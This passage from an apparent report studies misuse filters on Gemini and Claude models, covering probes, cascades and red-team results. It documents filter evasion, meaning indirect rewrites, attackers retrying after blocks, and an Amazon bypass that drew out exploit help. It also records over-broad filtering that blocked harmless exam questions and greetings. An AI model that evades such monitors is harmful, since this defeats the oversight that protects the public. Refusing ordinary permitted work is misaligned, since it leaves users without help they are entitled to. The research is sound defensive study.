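| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 0.6% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
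| Selected probe, stretches of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's best probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (text) | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (text) | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 2.2% |

The weighted error combines these rates with others, including results on longer conversations. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security request.

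Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but training then took 22 times as much computing. The new designs did nearly as well without training on long inputs. Long inputs also caused trouble for Flash Lite, the smallest text model, which missed more than half of the long attacks.

The selected probe flagged about half as many harmless security requests as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. This is the opposite of Anthropic's result for benign science, so probes do not always have a high false-alarm rate among professionals. The two studies differed in subject, training data and thresholds.

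### Requests rewritten to be less direct

The rewritten attacks are the closest either company's work comes to testing indirect phrasing. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short harmful request to be less direct. To avoid counting rewrites that had become harmless, an automated judge then checked that Gemini's reply to the new version was at least as harmful as an unprotected model's reply to the original.

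The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The probe also flagged more than twice as many harmless requests in ordinary traffic as Flash did. On a separate set that applied published jailbreaks to the same kind of request, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. The probe was therefore weak against less direct wording, not disguised requests in general, which agrees with Karne's results for indirect requests. AlphaEvolve's best probe missed only 28% of the rewritten requests, so some of this weakness depends on the probe's design.

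The researchers call this test adaptive red-teaming, but the final set contains only single attempts. In an earlier version, the attacking model received feedback on whether its previous attempts had worked and could try again up to nine times. Repeating the first attempt with fresh randomness worked better, so the researchers dropped the feedback. A persistent human attacker might make better use of it. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

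The best probes came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash in weighted error at less than a ten-thousandth of the computing cost. Google's cascade passes inputs whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. With Flash as the second stage, one setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The lowest error came from sending about 8% of inputs to Flash. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

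The two thresholds could affect how requests that describe a hazard without naming it are handled. If the description produces a weak signal, the probe's score may fall between the thresholds, and the request will go to the language model. If it produces no signal, the score will fall below both thresholds, and the request will pass without that check.

### When attackers can see the filter respond

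Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text filters because manipulating a model's activations is harder than manipulating its output. The red-teaming didn't test this claim separately, since attackers faced the probe and the text classifier together. In research settings, attackers who could access a model's internals or train the model have evaded probes. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a partial case of this on an open model.

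*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic monitor that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, to which Claude responds with a brief safety assessment of the conversation. Like a probe, the monitor reuses computation already done for the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the stronger classifier supplied the labels, a described hazard that the classifier failed to recognise would not count as a miss for the monitor.

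The assessments add less than 2% to computing costs, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026). But when Anthropic tested using them to block attacks immediately, the attacks' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could tell when they had been blocked and try something else. Anthropic instead uses the assessments afterward to find accounts that repeatedly raise serious flags. A filter can detect most misuse in ordinary traffic and still give weak protection against someone who keeps trying.

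### Costs that the computing figures leave out

A probe needs access to a model's activations, so a company that uses the model through someone else's service usually has to rely on text filters or the provider's built-in safeguards.

Each new model also needs its own probe, which must be trained, given a threshold and tested, including for whether it recognises hazards that are described but not named. Anthropic's early tests used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the final system reads activations from Sonnet 4.5. A text classifier can stay in use when the model changes, though it may need updating if the new model's knowledge covers hazards that the classifier's doesn't.

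Training a probe takes little computation once the activations are available, but the activations can be difficult to handle. Kramár and colleagues saved those of a single layer to disk so they could try new designs quickly. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used every layer, which produced so much data that recomputing the activations during training was faster than storing and reloading them.

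Someone must also check that the filters are running. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that software bugs and configuration errors could defeat even a good classifier, and they recommend testing the system end to end. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports an 11-month gap in coverage at Anthropic.

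## False positives reported after release

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Its filters were so broad that many harmless requests triggered them. Over the next three months, Anthropic rewrote the filters' rules and reported large falls in false alarms. These changes were not a controlled experiment, but they provide evidence of how much broad filters hinder ordinary users and how much the number of false alarms depends on the rules a filter learns to apply.

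### A weaker model instead of a refusal

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted partners, but Fable 5 has extra filters. In the launch announcement, Anthropic listed three areas the filters covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. A flagged request triggered a fallback, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request and the user saw a notice.

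When an older model answers flagged requests as a fallback, each false alarm does less harm. A student whose harmless question trips the filter still gets an answer, so the developer can flag more requests than it could reasonably refuse. An attacker whose request is flagged gets only the help the older model will provide. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 did.

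Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switched to a fallback model, while the main interface for developers blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason. Developers had to set up the fallback themselves.

The filters also covered the development of advanced AI. In the original design, Fable 5 would weaken its answers to these requests without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from researchers and developers within hours of the release, and by 11 June Anthropic had switched to a visible fallback. Hidden limits would have made the public record of false positives less complete, because users can't report a false alarm they don't notice.

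The cybersecurity filter reads both activations and text. It is a cascade modelled on Constitutional Classifiers++, with a probe as the first stage and a language model as the second. Anthropic's announcements describe the biology filters only as separate, smaller AI systems and do not specify whether these filters read text, activations or both.

### Greetings and exam questions

Anthropic warned at launch that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests flagged may be much smaller. If each request has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, a session of 50 requests has about a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. The session figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.05% flag rate of Constitutional Classifiers++, and that system also covered a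 much narrower range of subjects.

The false positives were also unevenly distributed, which the average does not show. A day after the launch, Claburn (2026) reported in The Register article *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were seeing refusals of harmless questions, with a greeting as the headline example.

A filter might flag "hello" because of something else in the conversation. On a help page for two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback. If Fable 5's filters worked the same way, a greeting typed in a folder of laboratory notes might have triggered one.

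*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, undated outside test, gives a clearer picture of which subjects were affected. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. The tester put each question to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's filters blocked 43.

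| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain why the filters blocked more high-school biology than virology, but the difference between biology and computer security is too large to be chance. The cybersecurity filter may have let every question through because it targets tasks such as building an attack, and exam questions test only knowledge.

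One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. A filter may flag such a question because it misapplies its rules or because the rules are too broad. Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so an overly broad rule is the more likely cause. A probe enforcing that rule would also have blocked the question, however accurately it identified the topic.

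In Claude Code, the blocked questions produced an error message instead of an answer from the older model. According to the test's write-up, one such error can halt a larger job that depends on the answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

The filters also made Fable 5 hard to evaluate. Its accuracy on the science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the filters on, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. If the test counted blocked questions as wrong and the model did equally well on the rest, the filters blocked about 40% of them all. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that fell back to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0%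 implies that roughly 15% of the tasks fell back.

### A suspension and a stricter coding filter

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's filters that led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

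Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

This trade-off follows from what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of requests that the filters block even though they are probably harmless. A wider margin makes a harmful request less likely to pass as harmless. It also means someone who gets slightly past the filter may reach only material that was unlikely to be dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier release.

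According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique reached only this margin. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws, and the work was routine defence. The company therefore accepted more false alarms among programmers to close a gap it considered minor.

### New rules for biology

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across the company's products in its own testing. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

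The change mainly helped people asking everyday health and educational questions, such as those about symptoms or lab results. Clinicians could also get more help. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic planned to serve people doing that work through programmes that give vetted researchers wider access.

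Anthropic said it kept these limits because legitimate and dangerous research can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Schwarz's same-topic pairs were designed to test this problem, but in the vaccine case even the requested action may be identical.

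Anthropic says the retrained classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no recall figure. The announcement also doesn't specify how much of the improvement came from the new rules and how much from the new training data. It mentions no change in what the filter reads.

### Fewer cybersecurity flags in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. MacRumors (2026) reported that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the figure as a fall in interventions per session for some users. These measures differ because interventions also include correct flags.

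Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is probably the August improvement, since Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Part of the change in cybersecurity came from redefining what to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the filters now let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, where only the machine-readable version is available, because attackers do this more often than defenders. The revised policy also reduced flags on defensive work such as fixing known flaws and responding to incidents.

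The filter kept its two-stage design, and Anthropic greatly reduced the burden on users without switching from text to activations or the reverse. This is good evidence that the policy can matter as much as the input. The two system cards describe the probe's function slightly differently. In Fable 5 it passed on traffic that looked suspicious, while in Fable 5.1 it passes on traffic related to cybersecurity. If the wording reflects a real change, the probe now mainly detects the topic and leaves more of the judgment to the language model. That would suit simple probes like Schwarz's, which mostly detected the topic.

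To compare false alarms, Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic had again chosen a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

The system card's refusal figures don't include false positives from the filters. In a test through the developer interface, Fable 5.1 refused none of a large set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran that test without the extra filters, so it measures the model's own caution. A user could still have triggered a filter with the same request.

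### Why missed requests stay out of the record

Users can see an unwanted fallback and complain about it. Someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it, and the conversation looks ordinary in the developer's logs. Researchers found the Amazon technique because they were looking for a weakness.

A drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether a filter has started to miss more harmful requests. Suppose a biology filter flags 1,000 requests in a week, two of which are harmful, and a new version flags 150. That is an 85% drop whether the 150 include both harmful requests, one or neither. Harmful requests are so rare that missing all of them would barely change the total.

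In Anthropic's internal evaluation of recall for cybersecurity, Fable 5.1's filters flagged every harmful example. They were about as hard for an automated attacker to get past as Fable 5's, and outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak. These results make a large loss of protection unlikely, but a filter that scores 100% on a test could still have become weaker on harder requests. Anthropic drew the requests for a separate test, on finding vulnerabilities, from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. The sample would therefore have left out any request the probes missed, perhaps because it described its subject without naming it.

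Narrower rules may also make indirect references harder to catch. Under the launch rules, a biology filter only had to detect that a request was about biology. A description of what a toxin does to the body would probably have been enough to trigger it, even if the filter couldn't identify the toxin. The August version has to allow questions about symptoms while still blocking toxicology research, so it may more often need to identify what a description refers to. Anthropic has not published separate results for indirect references, and a drop in recall on them would barely change the fallback figures.

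Checking stored conversations could help, and Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 for 30 days partly to find new attacks. But a random check would have to be very large. If 10 requests in a million are harmful and the filter misses all of them, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests, on average, to find one.
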